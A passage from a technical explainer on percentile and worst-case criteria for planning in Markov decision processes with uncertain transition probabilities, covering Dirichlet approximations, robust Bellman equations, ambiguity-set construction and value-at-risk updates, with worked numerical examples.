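An owner who looks only at averages takes the gamble at the end. One who optimises the 99% percentile waits one step, because the saving from delay outweighs the small added uncertainty. One who guards against costs five standard deviations above the mean repairs immediately. A sphere-like region that holds 99% of the joint distribution of 50 independent costs is wider still, with a radius of 8.7 standard deviations. The percentile criterion doesn't need such a region, because it requires only that the total cost stay below a certain level with 99% probability.

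### Dirichlet transitions

Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle because performance is no longer linear in them. They enter through the matrix inverse $(I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$, and the resulting performance follows no known distribution. Delage and Mannor therefore use the approximation that Mannor, Simester and colleagues had derived for the catalogue company.

Write $\hat P$ for the posterior mean of the transition probabilities under the policy, $\tilde P$ for the error $P^\pi - \hat P$, $\hat X$ for $(I - \gamma \hat P)^{-1}$, and $\hat V$ for the vector of values in the average model. Expanding the inverse in powers of the error gives

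$$V^\pi = \hat V + \gamma \hat X \tilde P \hat V + \gamma^2 \hat X \tilde P \hat X \tilde P \hat V + \dots$$

On average the second term vanishes, because the errors are centred on zero. The third doesn't, since it contains products of errors. Stopping there yields an estimate of the expected performance,

$$F(\pi) = q^\top \big(\hat V + \gamma^2 \hat X \hat Q \hat V\big), \qquad \hat Q = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde P \hat X \tilde P\big].$$

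The matrix $\hat Q$ depends only on the posterior covariances, which have a simple formula for a Dirichlet distribution, so the analyst can compute $F$ for any policy directly from the counts. (This assumes known rewards that depend on the state and action.)

For the customer who stays each month with probability 0.98 or 1.00, the value in the average model is 50.25 dollars and the correction adds 12.44. The approximation $F$ is therefore 62.69, compared with a true average of 66.78. If the two probabilities were 0.989 and 0.991, the correction would be 12 cents and $F$ would be within a tenth of a cent of the true average.

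Delage and Mannor's theorem, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state it, concerns the policy that maximises $F$. Let $N^*$ be the number of observations for the state-action pair that has the fewest. Then for $\delta$ up to 0.5 the percentile of this policy is within

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta N^*}}\right)$$

of the best percentile that any policy can reach. It is odd at first sight that a method which maximises an average should do well on a percentile. A short argument shows where the rate comes from.

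For any policy, let $m$ be the posterior mean of its performance and $\sigma$ the posterior standard deviation. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $\delta$ of any distribution lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\delta}$ from its mean, so the $\delta$ percentile is at least $m - \sigma/\sqrt{\delta}$. For $\delta$ up to 0.5, the percentile is also at most $m + \sigma$. With more data, $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N^*}$, and the error that $F$ makes in estimating $m$ shrinks faster. Every policy's percentile therefore approaches its mean, and once all the gaps are small, the policy with the highest mean has close to the highest percentile. The $\sqrt{\delta}$ in the theorem comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose because it holds for distributions of any shape. At $\delta = 0.05$ it allows for 4.5 standard deviations, where a normal distribution would need 1.645.

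### What maximising F does for risk

The argument also shows that $F$ has no term that penalises risk. $F$ doesn't depend on $\delta$, so maximising it gives the same policy whether the analyst tolerates a 1% or a 40% chance of falling short. In a one-step problem the correction disappears and $F$ is the posterior mean. In the example with 11 trials, maximising $F$ would therefore select the new action even at $\delta = 0.05$, where the percentile criterion favours the known one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the allowed gap is wide when $N^* = 11$, and with ten times the data the two criteria agree.

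With several steps, the correction can even favour an option that the percentile criterion ranks lower. Suppose the shop compares the uncertain customer, who may be worth 34 or 100 dollars, with a customer known to be worth 55. $F$ ranks the uncertain customer first, at 62.69 against 55. The known customer ranks first in the average model, which has no correction, and also at the 5th percentile, at 55 against 34. The correction is positive here because the uncertain transition leads back to a profitable state, so a higher transition probability raises the value more than an equally lower one reduces it. If the transition leads back to a costly state, such as a patient returning to hospital, the correction is negative. The correction does not measure the risk of falling short in either case.

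The correction is also small compared with the gap between the mean and the percentile, which it leaves out. Suppose the log contains $N$ observations of a customer's decision to stay, and the estimated probability is 0.99. With $N = 10{,}000$, the correction is about 12 cents, while the standard deviation of the value is 2.49 dollars, so the 5th percentile is about 4 dollars below the mean. With a million observations, the correction is a tenth of a cent and the standard deviation is 25 cents. The correction falls in proportion to $1/N$, while the gap falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the policy that is best in the average model, with no correction, also comes within the theorem's rate of the best percentile. The correction may well improve the average result when data are scarce, but the rate is not evidence that it does.

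The dependence on $N^*$ is a more practical worry. In the log where the shop had shown one advertisement 10,000 times and the other 20 times, $N^*$ is 20. To halve the theorem's error term, the shop would need four times as many observations of the rarer advertisement, and showing the popular one more often wouldn't help. If the behaviour policy always chose the same action in some state, $N^*$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is common in logs from a baseline policy, because companies and clinics mostly follow fixed rules.

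The analyst also cannot get a guaranteed level from the theorem, because the $O$ hides a constant that grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The analyst can still estimate the chosen policy's percentile from models drawn from the posterior, but does not know whether some other policy has a much better one.

Maximising $F$ is not straightforward either, because $F$ isn't a concave function of the policy and can have several peaks. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz describe the case of independent Dirichlet priors as efficiently solvable, which somewhat overstates how easy it is. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say more carefully that $F$ can be evaluated efficiently and that global search methods have found useful policies in practice. In 2007 Mannor called the problem tractable up to about 1,000 states with the solvers of the time. Later work has mostly returned to the percentile itself and looked for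 better approximations.

### Dependence on the prior

Every percentile so far depends on a prior, and in the example with 11 trials the choice of prior can change the decision. The uniform prior added one imaginary observation to each of the three counts. Another analyst might add a third of an observation to each, and a more cautious analyst might add three. All these priors treat the three states alike, and none is obviously unreasonable. At $\delta = 0.10$, again using the normal approximation, the new action's level is 4.92 with a third of an observation, 4.73 with one and 4.44 with three. The known action is worth 4.8, so only the analyst who adds a third of an observation switches. With 110 trials, the level is 5.86 with a third of an observation and 5.75 with three, and all three analysts switch.

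The prior matters less as data accumulate, but a percentile criterion is most useful when data are scarce and the prior still matters. This problem is worse in a large MDP, where most state-action pairs may have only a handful of observations even when the total is large.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues reply that any learning method for large problems needs some form of regularisation, meaning a pull towards simple or expected answers, and that a prior is one way to supply it. This is a fair defence of using priors to find good policies, but a weaker defence of the guarantee. A regulariser only has to improve the result, which the analyst can check on fresh data, whereas the truth of "this policy reaches 4.92 with probability 90%" depends on the prior. They also mention PAC-Bayesian bounds, which use a prior where it fits the data but remain valid where it doesn't, though work on these bounds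 was almost entirely theoretical at the time.

A second reply is to build a better prior. With independent Dirichlet distributions, observations of one state-action pair provide no information about any other. Behzadian and colleagues consider hierarchical priors more practical, because they generalise between states even when there are far fewer observations than states. In these priors, the transition probabilities of different states come from a common distribution, which the analyst learns from all the data.

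Suppose a shop has shown an advertisement twice in each of 1,000 states, and 5% of the showings led to a click. For a state with no clicks, an independent uniform prior gives a posterior mean click rate of 25% with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, which is implausible given the data from the other 999 states. If the pooled data suggest a common prior equivalent to 5 clicks in 100 showings, the same state has a posterior mean of 4.9% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The common prior makes the percentile of any policy that uses the advertisement far more informative without requiring new observations.

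When states share information, two observations will hardly move the estimate for an unusual state, say one with a true click rate of 30%, away from the common rate. Sharing also means that the states' errors are no longer independent. If the common rate is too high, it is too high for every state, and the errors add up instead of cancelling. The formula for $\hat Q$ uses a separate covariance for each state and leaves out these shared errors, so the approximation and its theorem don't carry over to hierarchical priors without changes, though drawing models from the posterior still works.

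Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, instead require less than a full prior. The analyst specifies nested sets of parameters, each with its own confidence level, for example one range that contains the true click rate with probability at least 50% and a wider one that contains it with probability at least 95%. Many distributions fit such a description, and the analyst plans for the least favourable of them. This approach fits well with the way statisticians report confidence regions. But someone still has to supply the sets, and a set that is too narrow misleads in the same way as an overconfident prior.

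## What does planning for the worst plausible model guarantee?

The worst-case criterion doesn't depend on a prior if the analyst builds the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ from the data alone. It ranks each policy by its robust value, which is its lowest performance across the models in $\mathcal{P}$. Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*) and Iyengar (*Robust dynamic programming*, 2002) independently found that, for a large class of ambiguity sets, planning by this criterion takes little more computation than ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui published their full article, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, in 2005.

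### The game and the robust Bellman equation

Both papers treat planning as a game. The analyst chooses a policy, and an adversary who has seen it chooses the model in $\mathcal{P}$ under which it performs worst. An MDP with such an adversary is called a robust MDP. The adversary is only a convenient way to describe taking the minimum over $\mathcal{P}$, so the analyst need not believe that the real environment is hostile.

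In the simplest case, each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible distributions over next states, and the adversary may combine any member of one set with any members of the others. Such an ambiguity set is rectangular. The highest value $v(s)$ that a policy can guarantee from a starting state $s$ then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \Big\}.$$

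Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning in MDPs. The analyst solves it by starting from arbitrary values, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

Here is one update for a shop choosing between advertisements A and B. There is no immediate reward, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the next state's current value is 20 if the customer adds a product, 10 if they keep browsing and 0 if they leave. Each advertisement's ambiguity set contains all distributions within some $L_1$ distance of the observed frequencies. This distance is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B because the shop has shown B sixteen times as often.

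| Next state | Value | A, observed | A, worst case | B, observed | B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a product | 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Keeps browsing | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Leaves | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Discounted average | | 9.90 | 6.30 | 8.55 | 7.65 |

The adversary moves probability from the best next state to the worst. As before, a distance of 0.4 lets it move 0.2. If the distance for A were 0.8, the adversary could move 0.4. It would take all 0.3 from "adds a product" and another 0.1 from "keeps browsing", and A would be worth 3.60.

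The shop would show A if it relied on the observed frequencies. The robust update selects B and sets $v(s)$ to 7.65, which is then used to update every state that can lead to $s$. Taking the minimum over the plausible models lowers the values of advertisements with few observations more, which counteracts an ordinary search's tendency to favour them.

Most of the computation in such an update is sorting the next states by value. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of states. Nilim and El Ghaoui use sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a distance measure derived from likelihoods, and find the minimum with a one-dimensional search. They object to the older practice of giving each transition probability its own interval, because intervals can describe statistical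 uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

### Why rectangular sets are easy and general sets are hard

The adversary's choice at the first step affects the probabilities of the next states, and everything else depends on its later choices. In a rectangular set, the first choice doesn't restrict the later ones, so the analyst can compute the worst future from each next state separately and then minimise over the first step alone. Iyengar's proof of the robust Bellman equation consists mainly of this argument. He describes rectangularity as a form of independence and warns that such an adversary isn't always an appropriate model.

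The recursion also seems to let the adversary change the transition probabilities between visits to the same state-action pair, whereas an analyst who estimates a set from a log assumes that the true probabilities are fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that this difference doesn't affect the result with discounting and an infinite horizon. The worst response to a policy at a given state-action pair is the same at every visit, so the adversary gains nothing by changing it. With a horizon of $N$ steps, the results can differ, but the gap shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^N$.

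When the adversary chooses the transition distribution separately for each state-action pair, some deterministic policy is optimal. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to uncertainty sets in which the adversary chooses separately for each state, but the distributions for different actions in a state may be linked. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the analyst may then need a randomised policy. Suppose one drug cures a share $p$ of patients and another cures $1-p$, with $p$ anywhere from 0 to 1. If the adversary can choose a different $p$ for each drug, neither drug cures anyone in the worst case. If it must choose a single $p$, a clinic that always gives the same drug cures nobody in the worst case, but one that tosses a coin for each patient cures half of them on average, whatever $p$ is.

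Memory can also improve the guarantee. Suppose one drug always works and the other never does, and the same drug works for every patient. The clinic can toss a coin for the first patient and use the drug that works from then on. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes, gives an example with this structure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy with memory guarantees 4.29, while the best policy without memory guarantees 2.37. The gain would disappear if an adversary could change which drug works from one patient to the next.

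For a general ambiguity set, even computing the robust value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément's notes prove this with an example that involves no decisions at all, adapted from a proof by Goh and coauthors. A traveller moves at random between ten towns and earns 1 at each visit home. The adversary sets the probabilities of moving along each road, under the condition that the probabilities of arriving in each town also add up to one. This condition ties the towns together, and it keeps the average time between visits home at ten steps or fewer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the traveller's performance is therefore at least

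$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9^{10}} \approx 1.535.$$

The worst case equals this number only if the traveller returns home after exactly ten steps every time, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. So computing the worst case is at least as hard as deciding whether the road network allows such a trip, which is NP-hard. The set in this example is convex, so convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the robust value is NP-hard in general.

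### From coverage to a lower bound

Suppose the analyst has constructed $\mathcal{P}$ so that it contains the true transition probabilities $P^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, the minimum over the set can't exceed the value at $P^*$:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \rho(\pi, P) \;\le\; \rho(\pi, P^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set of plausible models contains the true model, so the robust value is a lower bound on true performance.

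Whether $\mathcal{P}$ contains $P^*$ depends on the data and the true model, not on which policy the analyst is considering. If the set contains $P^*$, the bounds for every policy hold at once, including the bound for whichever policy the analyst picks after searching all $2^{64}$ policies in the catalogue problem. Searching over robust values therefore doesn't raise the failure rate, whereas picking the best-looking of ten separate estimates did. The analyst can use the whole log both to choose a policy and to bound its performance, without holding back test data.

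*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) proves the result both for confidence regions and for sets that contain $1-\delta$ of the posterior probability. The proof assumes nothing about the behaviour policy, only that the next states in the log were drawn from the true transition probabilities.

Petrik and Russell show that a policy's bound can hold even if the uncertainty set doesn't contain the true model. It is enough that, for each action the policy takes, the worst-case average of the robust values is no higher than their average under the true probabilities. This allows smaller sets, shaped to fit the values that matter. Because the bound is absolute, it doesn't by itself show that a policy improves on an uncertain baseline.

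### How large the set has to be

For $L_1$ sets around the observed frequencies, a short calculation gives a sufficient radius. The $L_1$ distance between the true and observed distributions is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. There are $2^{|S|} - 2$ groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability of a given group exceeds its observed frequency by more than $\psi/2$ with probability at most $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$, where $n$ is the number of observations of the state-action pair. Adding up these failure probabilities over all groups and all $|S||A|$ pairs, setting the total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\psi$ gives

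$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{|S||A|\,(2^{|S|} - 2)}{\delta}}.$$

With 25 states, 4 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 observations per state-action pair, the radius is about 0.71. The largest possible $L_1$ distance between two distributions is 2, so the adversary can move more than a third of the probability at every pair. With 12 observations or fewer per pair, the radius exceeds 2 and the set contains every possible transition distribution.

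The number of states affects the radius far more here than the confidence level does. The logarithm is 24.9, and the $2^{|S|}$ groups contribute 17.3 of that, while $\delta$ contributes only 3.0. An analyst who accepted a 50% chance of failure would still need a radius of 0.67. If an analyst knew beforehand how the states rank by value, far fewer groups would matter and Petrik and Russell's radius would be 0.47, but analysts seldom know the ranking before solving the problem.

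A radius of 0.71 can make the bound useless. With $\gamma = 0.99$, consider the customer who brings in 1 dollar a month and stays with probability 0.99, and whose log shows 99 stays in 100 months. If this customer is part of the model with 25 states, the adversary can lower the probability of staying to 0.64, which reduces the customer's value from 50 dollars to 2.71 dollars. A 95% binomial bound on this one probability would be 0.953, which makes the customer worth about 18 dollars. The rest of the drop comes from covering all 100 state-action pairs and every set of next states at once, using an inequality that has to hold for any distribution.

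### Every parameter at its worst together

A second source of conservatism is that a rectangular set allows every transition probability to be at its worst at the same time. This would remain even if each separate set were as small as possible. Suppose a policy's performance is the sum of contributions from 25 states, each estimated with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst allows for every estimate being two standard deviations too high, the worst case is 50 below the estimated sum. The standard deviation of the total error is only 5, so the analyst is guarding against a shortfall of ten standard deviations.

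A rectangular set can also misrepresent errors that share a cause. For example, customers' sensitivity to price might hurt a policy in one state and help it in another. The adversary can make the same customers sensitive in the first state and insensitive in the second, even though no real population would behave that way.

Building the transition probabilities from a few common factors, and letting the adversary choose those factors, tightens the bound less than researchers had hoped. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the usual recursion finds the robust value of a policy for such sets only if rewards don't depend on the next state. In that case, the robust value is the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, so the bound is no tighter. They also prove that if rewards may take any form, the recursion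 works only for rectangular sets.

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) give each state nominal parameters and a set of possible deviations, but let the adversary use deviations at most $D$ times. Setting $D$ to zero ignores uncertainty, and a large enough $D$ gives the rectangular worst case. If the adversary must choose in advance which states deviate, the problem is NP-hard even when each set is a line segment, although it is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

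The version that they can solve efficiently lets the adversary decide as events unfold, and lets the decision maker see each deviation after it has happened. The analyst adds the number $d$ of deviations still available to the state and works backwards from the end. For $d \ge 1$ the recursion is

$$v_t(s,d) = \max_a \min\Big\{ q_t(s,d,a,p^0_s,r^0_s),\; \min_{(p,r) \in \mathcal{U}_s} q_t(s,d-1,a,p,r) \Big\},$$

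where $q_t$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value at the next stage, $p^0_s$ and $r^0_s$ are the nominal parameters, and $\mathcal{U}_s$ is the set of possible deviations. The adversary either leaves the parameters alone and keeps its budget, or deviates and has one deviation fewer for later. When $d$ is zero, only the nominal parameters remain. The method escapes the limits on non-rectangular sets because the policy can depend on $d$ as well as on the original state.

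Mannor and colleagues mention routing a helicopter around storms as an application. Suppose a flight has three stages. On each stage, the direct route earns 10, or 5 in a storm, and a detour earns 8 in any weather. A rectangular adversary can send a storm every time, so the pilot always takes the detour and is guaranteed 24. If at most one storm can occur, the recursive solution is to fly direct on the first stage. If the storm comes then, the pilot flies direct for the rest of the trip and earns 25 in all. If it doesn't, the pilot takes the detour twice and earns 26. The guarantee therefore rises from 24 to 25. But the pilot takes no detours after the first storm, so the flight earns 15 if all three stages are stormy.

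The guarantee therefore depends on choosing $D$ well. If each stage $t$ deviates independently with probability $\alpha_t$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviations is at most

$$\sum_t \alpha_t + \frac{1}{3} \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \left( 1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18 \sum_t \alpha_t}{\ln(1/\delta)}} \right).$$

For 100 stages with $\alpha_t = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 11 deviations, whereas a rectangular set would allow 100. The formula assumes that deviations at different stages are independent. If a recession changed customers' behaviour for months, the count could easily exceed 11.

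Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. On a normal day about 10 customers come, but on a rush day 20 arrive together. They drew rush days independently, as the theorem assumes, and ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of three rush probabilities. With a budget near the expected number of rush days, the policy performed about as well as one computed with knowledge of the rush probability. Policies that planned for no rush days, or for a rush every day, did worse.

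The method suits occasional shocks like these better than it suits sampling error. In a model estimated from a log, nearly every transition probability is slightly wrong, so a count of deviations would immediately reach its maximum. The paper has a variant for this situation that counts each deviation in proportion to its size.

Xu and Mannor's nested sets soften the worst case differently, by giving extreme parameters less weight. The analyst plans for the least favourable distribution that fits several confidence levels, and Xu and Mannor prove that this reduces to a standard robust MDP with a single ambiguity set. One update for advertisement A shows why. Suppose the true distribution lies within distance 0.1 of the observed frequencies with probability at least 50%, and within 0.4 with probability at least 95%. The remaining 5% of the probability may fall anywhere.

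The least favourable distribution puts each share of probability on the worst point that its set allows. Before discounting, those points are worth 10, 7 and 0, so the average is

$$0.50 \times 10 + 0.45 \times 7 + 0.05 \times 0 = 8.15,$$

or about 7.3 after discounting. A single next-state distribution gives the same result, namely the average of the three worst points, which is 0.17, 0.475 and 0.355. If the analyst forms every such weighted average, taking one point from each nested set, the averages make up one ambiguity set, and the ordinary robust update over it finds the same minimum.

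This works because a single update is linear in the transition probabilities, so only their mean matters. The same holds over many steps if the probabilities vary independently across states and are drawn afresh at every visit. If a customer instead returns each month with the same unknown probability, average performance also depends on the spread of that probability's possible values.

The 7.3 for advertisement A is higher than the 6.3 from planning with the 0.4 set alone, but it bounds a different quantity. If the 0.4 set contains the true distribution with probability 95%, A is worth at least 6.3 with that probability. The 7.3 is a lower bound on A's average value over the possible distributions, and A may be worth less than 7.3 under many of them.

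## How close can tractable methods come to the best percentile?

Robust planning gives the analyst a policy $\hat\pi$ and a guaranteed level $\hat\rho$, its robust value. Write $y(\hat\pi)$ for the percentile that this policy really reaches under the posterior, and $y^*$ for the best percentile that any policy reaches. If the ambiguity set holds a share $1-\delta$ of the posterior, then

$$\hat\rho \;\le\; y(\hat\pi) \;\le\; y^*.$$

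The guarantee can be far below the best percentile. Part of the gap may come from a loose bound, and part from choosing a worse policy.

The decision with 11 trials can show either a loose guarantee or a suboptimal policy, depending on the known action's value. At $\delta = 0.20$, the new action's percentile was 5.14 and its worst case over the set was 3.73. If the known action were worth 3.5, robust planning would pick the new action, which is also the best choice by the percentile criterion. The whole gap of 1.41 would then be slack in the guarantee, and the analyst could remove it with little computation by drawing fresh models from the posterior and evaluating the chosen policy in each. If the known action were worth 4.8, robust planning would pick it instead. Its guarantee would be exact, but the new action would be better by the percentile criterion, and re-evaluating the chosen policy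 would not reveal this.

### The span of an ambiguity set

Behzadian and colleagues bound the total distance. Let $\hat v$ be the robust values of the states and $\hat z_{s,a} = r_{s,a} + \gamma \hat v$ the value of each possible next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The span of the ambiguity set is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the average of these values:

$$\beta_{s,a} = \max_{p_1, p_2 \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} (p_1 - p_2)^\top \hat z_{s,a}.$$

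Their theorem states that for $\delta$ below one half,

$$0 \;\le\; y^* - \hat\rho \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_{s,a} \beta_{s,a}.$$

If the true model lies in the set, one step of planning with the worst case undervalues the true future by at most the largest span $\beta$. Over many steps, the errors add up to at most $\beta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \beta/(1-\gamma)$. The set contains the true model with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, so with at least that probability no policy performs better than $\hat\rho + \beta/(1-\gamma)$. The policy with the best percentile performs at least as well as $y^*$, also with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because $\delta$ is below one half, both bounds must hold together in some model, so $y^*$ is at most $\hat\rho + \beta/(1-\gamma)$.

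The bound's numerical value is usually too large to be useful. For example, advertisement A has next states worth 20, 10 and 0, and its set has $L_1$ radius 0.4. The average next value ranges from 7 to 15 over that set. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted span is therefore 7.2, and the theorem allows a loss of 72, more than three times the value of the best next state. The maximum includes advertisement A even when the robust policy never shows it, as it should, because avoiding A may be the mistake.

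The theorem does give a way to compare sets. A set can be very wide without loss if it is wide only in directions that hardly change the value. For example, if two next states have the same value, it makes no difference how the adversary divides probability between them. Earlier methods looked for the smallest-volume set that held enough of the posterior, but volume counts width equally in every direction, whether or not it affects the value.

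### Reshaping the set

To change the shape, Behzadian and colleagues give each next state a weight and measure distance from the posterior mean $\bar p$ by $\sum_i w_i |p_i - \bar p_i|$. A large weight on a state keeps the adversary from changing its probability much. For a set of radius $\psi$, the span is at most

$$2 \psi \, \max_i \frac{|z_i - \lambda|}{w_i}$$

for any reference value $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed and the squared weights adding up to one, the bound is smallest when each $w_i$ is proportional to $|z_i - \lambda|$, so the states with unusual values get the large weights. The whole method has five steps:

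1. Solve the MDP for the average model, which gives provisional values $z$.
2. With equal weights, find the radius at which each state-action pair's set holds a share $1 - \delta/(|S||A|)$ of the models drawn from the posterior.
3. Compute new weights from the provisional values.
4. Find the radius again, because a set with new weights may hold too little of the posterior.
5. Solve the robust MDP with the reshaped sets.

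The weights come from the average model and may not suit the robust values, so the method may not find the best shape. The guarantee still holds because it depends only on the coverage restored in step 4.

Behzadian and colleagues use an example, which Lobo and colleagues later reused, with a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and $\delta = 0.2$. The value is $0.25 - 1.25\,p_3$, so it depends only on $p_3$, the probability of the third outcome. They report a guaranteed return of −0.06 with equal weights and 0.16 with weights in the ratio 0.25 : 0.25 : 1. The second set has about the same volume as the first but half the span.

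Neither figure should be taken as exact. The weights and radius that Lobo and colleagues state don't reproduce them, and no set with the required coverage can guarantee more than the best percentile, which is 0.153. Their figure for equal weights was 0.025. But the direction of the effect is right, and one case can be worked out exactly. Suppose the set limits only $p_3$, to an interval centred on its mean of 0.048. An interval that holds 80% of the posterior reaches up to 0.092 and guarantees 0.13. This is about 0.02 below the best percentile because the interval also has a lower end, which excludes some models in which the third outcome almost never happens.

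The choice of $\lambda$ can matter too. The weights in the example correspond to $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = -0.375$, halfway between the highest and lowest values, all three weights would be equal and the set would keep its shape. But Behzadian and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that optimising $\lambda$ brought no significant improvement.

They tested the method on five standard problems with 20 observations per state-action pair and $\delta = 0.05$. The table gives the guaranteed loss for $L_1$ sets, which is the best return in the average model minus the guarantee, divided by the absolute value of that return. The loss can exceed 1 when the returns or the guarantee are negative.

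| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, reshaped | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (6 states) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement (10 states) | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth (about 50 states) | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory (about 30 states) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole (200 states) | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

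In RiverSwim, where a swimmer tries to get upstream, reshaping raised the Bayesian guarantee from 25,252 to 47,284, compared with 63,080 in the average model. Across all problems, it reduced the loss by a geometric mean factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one. The gains varied widely between problems. The inventory guarantee rose from 3.64 to 15.0, still less than a tenth of the 163.1 in the average model. In the frequentist setting, reshaping made little difference in population growth and cart-pole.

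The Bayesian guarantees may not hold at 95%, because only 20 models were drawn from each posterior, according to the appendix. RiverSwim has 12 state-action pairs, so each pair's set should hold 99.6% of its posterior, and 20 draws are too few to estimate that cut-off. A set that just reaches the farthest of 20 draws holds about 95% of the posterior on average, and 12 such sets, if independent, would all contain the truth only about 56% of the time. The bound may still hold more often than that, because it can hold even when a set misses the truth. The frequentist results have a different weakness. Behzadian and colleagues derived new inequalities for weighted distances, so their method can work without a prior. These inequalities require weights chosen from separate data, but in the experiments they used the same data to choose the weights and to apply the inequalities.

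### Why the set need not contain the true model

A credible region is a set of models that contains $1-\delta$ of the posterior probability. Petrik and Russel showed that the bound can hold even if the true model lies outside the set used to compute it, so a Bayesian guarantee doesn't require that set to be a credible region.

A credible region protects for every possible assignment of values to the next states at once, but the analyst needs protection only for the robust values $\hat v$ that the calculation ends with. In the Bayesian reading, $\hat v$ is fixed once the data are in and only the model is random, so a smaller set can be enough. In the frequentist reading, $\hat v$ is random because the data are, and the set must protect for any values the data might have produced. Using a smaller set there requires further argument.

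Suppose, for example, that the posterior errors in two independent directions are standard normal and $\delta = 0.05$. A disc of radius 1.645 reaches exactly to the 5th percentile in every direction, so its worst case is correct for any single set of values, even though the disc contains only 74% of the posterior. A disc that contains 95% needs a radius of 2.45, and planning with it makes the safety margin about 50% larger for no benefit.

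The set should fit $\hat v$, which itself depends on the set. Petrik and Russel's method, as Lobo and colleagues describe it, alternates between robust planning and adjusting the size of the sets.

### Taking a percentile at every step

Lobo and colleagues avoid the circle by not building a set at all. They replace the worst case in the robust Bellman equation by a percentile, or value at risk, over the posterior:

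$$v(s) = \max_a \; \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[\, \tilde p_{s,a}^\top (r_{s,a} + \gamma v) \,\big],$$

where $\tilde p_{s,a}$ is the random vector of transition probabilities and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ is the level that the quantity in brackets reaches with probability $1-\alpha$. The analyst draws models from the posterior, computes the average next value in each, sorts the results and reads off the percentile. Repeating the update converges as quickly as the ordinary one, since each round still shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$.

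We return to the shop's two advertisements, with 20 showings of A and 320 of B in the proportions used before, a uniform prior and $\alpha = 0.05$. Under a normal approximation, A's average next value has mean 10.87 and standard deviation 1.46, so its discounted 5th percentile is 7.62. B's has mean 9.50 and standard deviation 0.22, which gives a discounted 5th percentile of 8.23, so the update selects B. An elliptical credible region holding 95% of each posterior would also select B, but it would give lower values, 6.56 for A and 8.08 for B. These would then reduce the value of every earlier state.

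Lobo and colleagues prove that their update is equivalent to robust planning over the set of all distributions whose average next value is at least the percentile. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, this set contains every distribution with $p_3$ at most 0.077, and its worst case is exactly the best percentile, 0.153.

They also compare sizes as data accumulate and the posterior becomes normal. In at least one direction, any credible region is larger than the set implied by the percentile update by a factor of

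$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{|S|-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

where the numerator is the radius that holds a share $1-\alpha$ of a normal distribution in $|S|-1$ dimensions and the denominator is the radius needed in one. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the factor is 1.5 with 3 possible next states, 3.7 with 25 and 6.7 with 100.

Setting $\alpha = \delta/|S|$ extends the guarantee to many steps. A deterministic policy takes one action in each state, so only $|S|$ one-step bounds have to hold together, and they all do with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case, each state's computed value is at most the expected return from taking one step in the true MDP and then receiving the computed value of the next state. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the computed value is also at most the policy's true value.

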